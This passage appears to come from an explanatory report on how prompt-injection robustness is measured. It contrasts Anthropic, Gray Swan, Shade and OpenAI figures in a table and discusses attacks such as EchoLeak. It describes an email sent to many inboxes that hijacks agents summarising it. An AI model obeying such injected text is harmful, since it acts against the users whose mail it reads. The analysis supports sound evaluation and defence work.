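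A benchmark can change while keeping its name. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, while the card for Fable 5.1 gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. Between the two, Gray Swan's benchmark had gained new scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic had dropped models that contestants had attacked directly, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than models that nobody targeted. Anthropic's comparisons with other companies' models are also complicated by the fact that Gray Swan tested those models through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards.

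The units differ as well:

| Source | What the percentage counts | Attacks | Injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Successes among attacks that the model encountered | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | Off and on |
| Anthropic, Gray Swan's benchmark | Chance of at least one success in 1, 10 or 15 attempts | Fixed, chosen because they had worked on several models | Off |
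| Anthropic, Shade | Successful attempts, and scenarios broken at least once | Trained on the same scenarios, 200 attempts each | Off and on |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | A robustness score, higher is better | Known attacks | Not stated |
| *EchoLeak*; Chaikin and Sahib | Nothing, as each describes a single route that worked | Built for one product | The product's own |

No rate can be calculated from the last row, because Aim Labs and Brave published working attacks without saying how many attempts had failed, and Microsoft had already fixed the flaw in its product by then. A low average rate doesn't rule out such an attack, since a rare text can work nearly every time while most others fail.

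This affects how to read a warning in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. If each agent had the 0.1% chance from Gray Swan's benchmark, the attacker could expect one success. If the email were one of the rare texts that work reliably on a common model, nearly all the inboxes using that model would be compromised, and if it were an ordinary text, probably none would. The expected number of successes is the same in both cases, but a company deciding whether to let agents read its customers' mail would want to know which case applies, and published rates don't show this.
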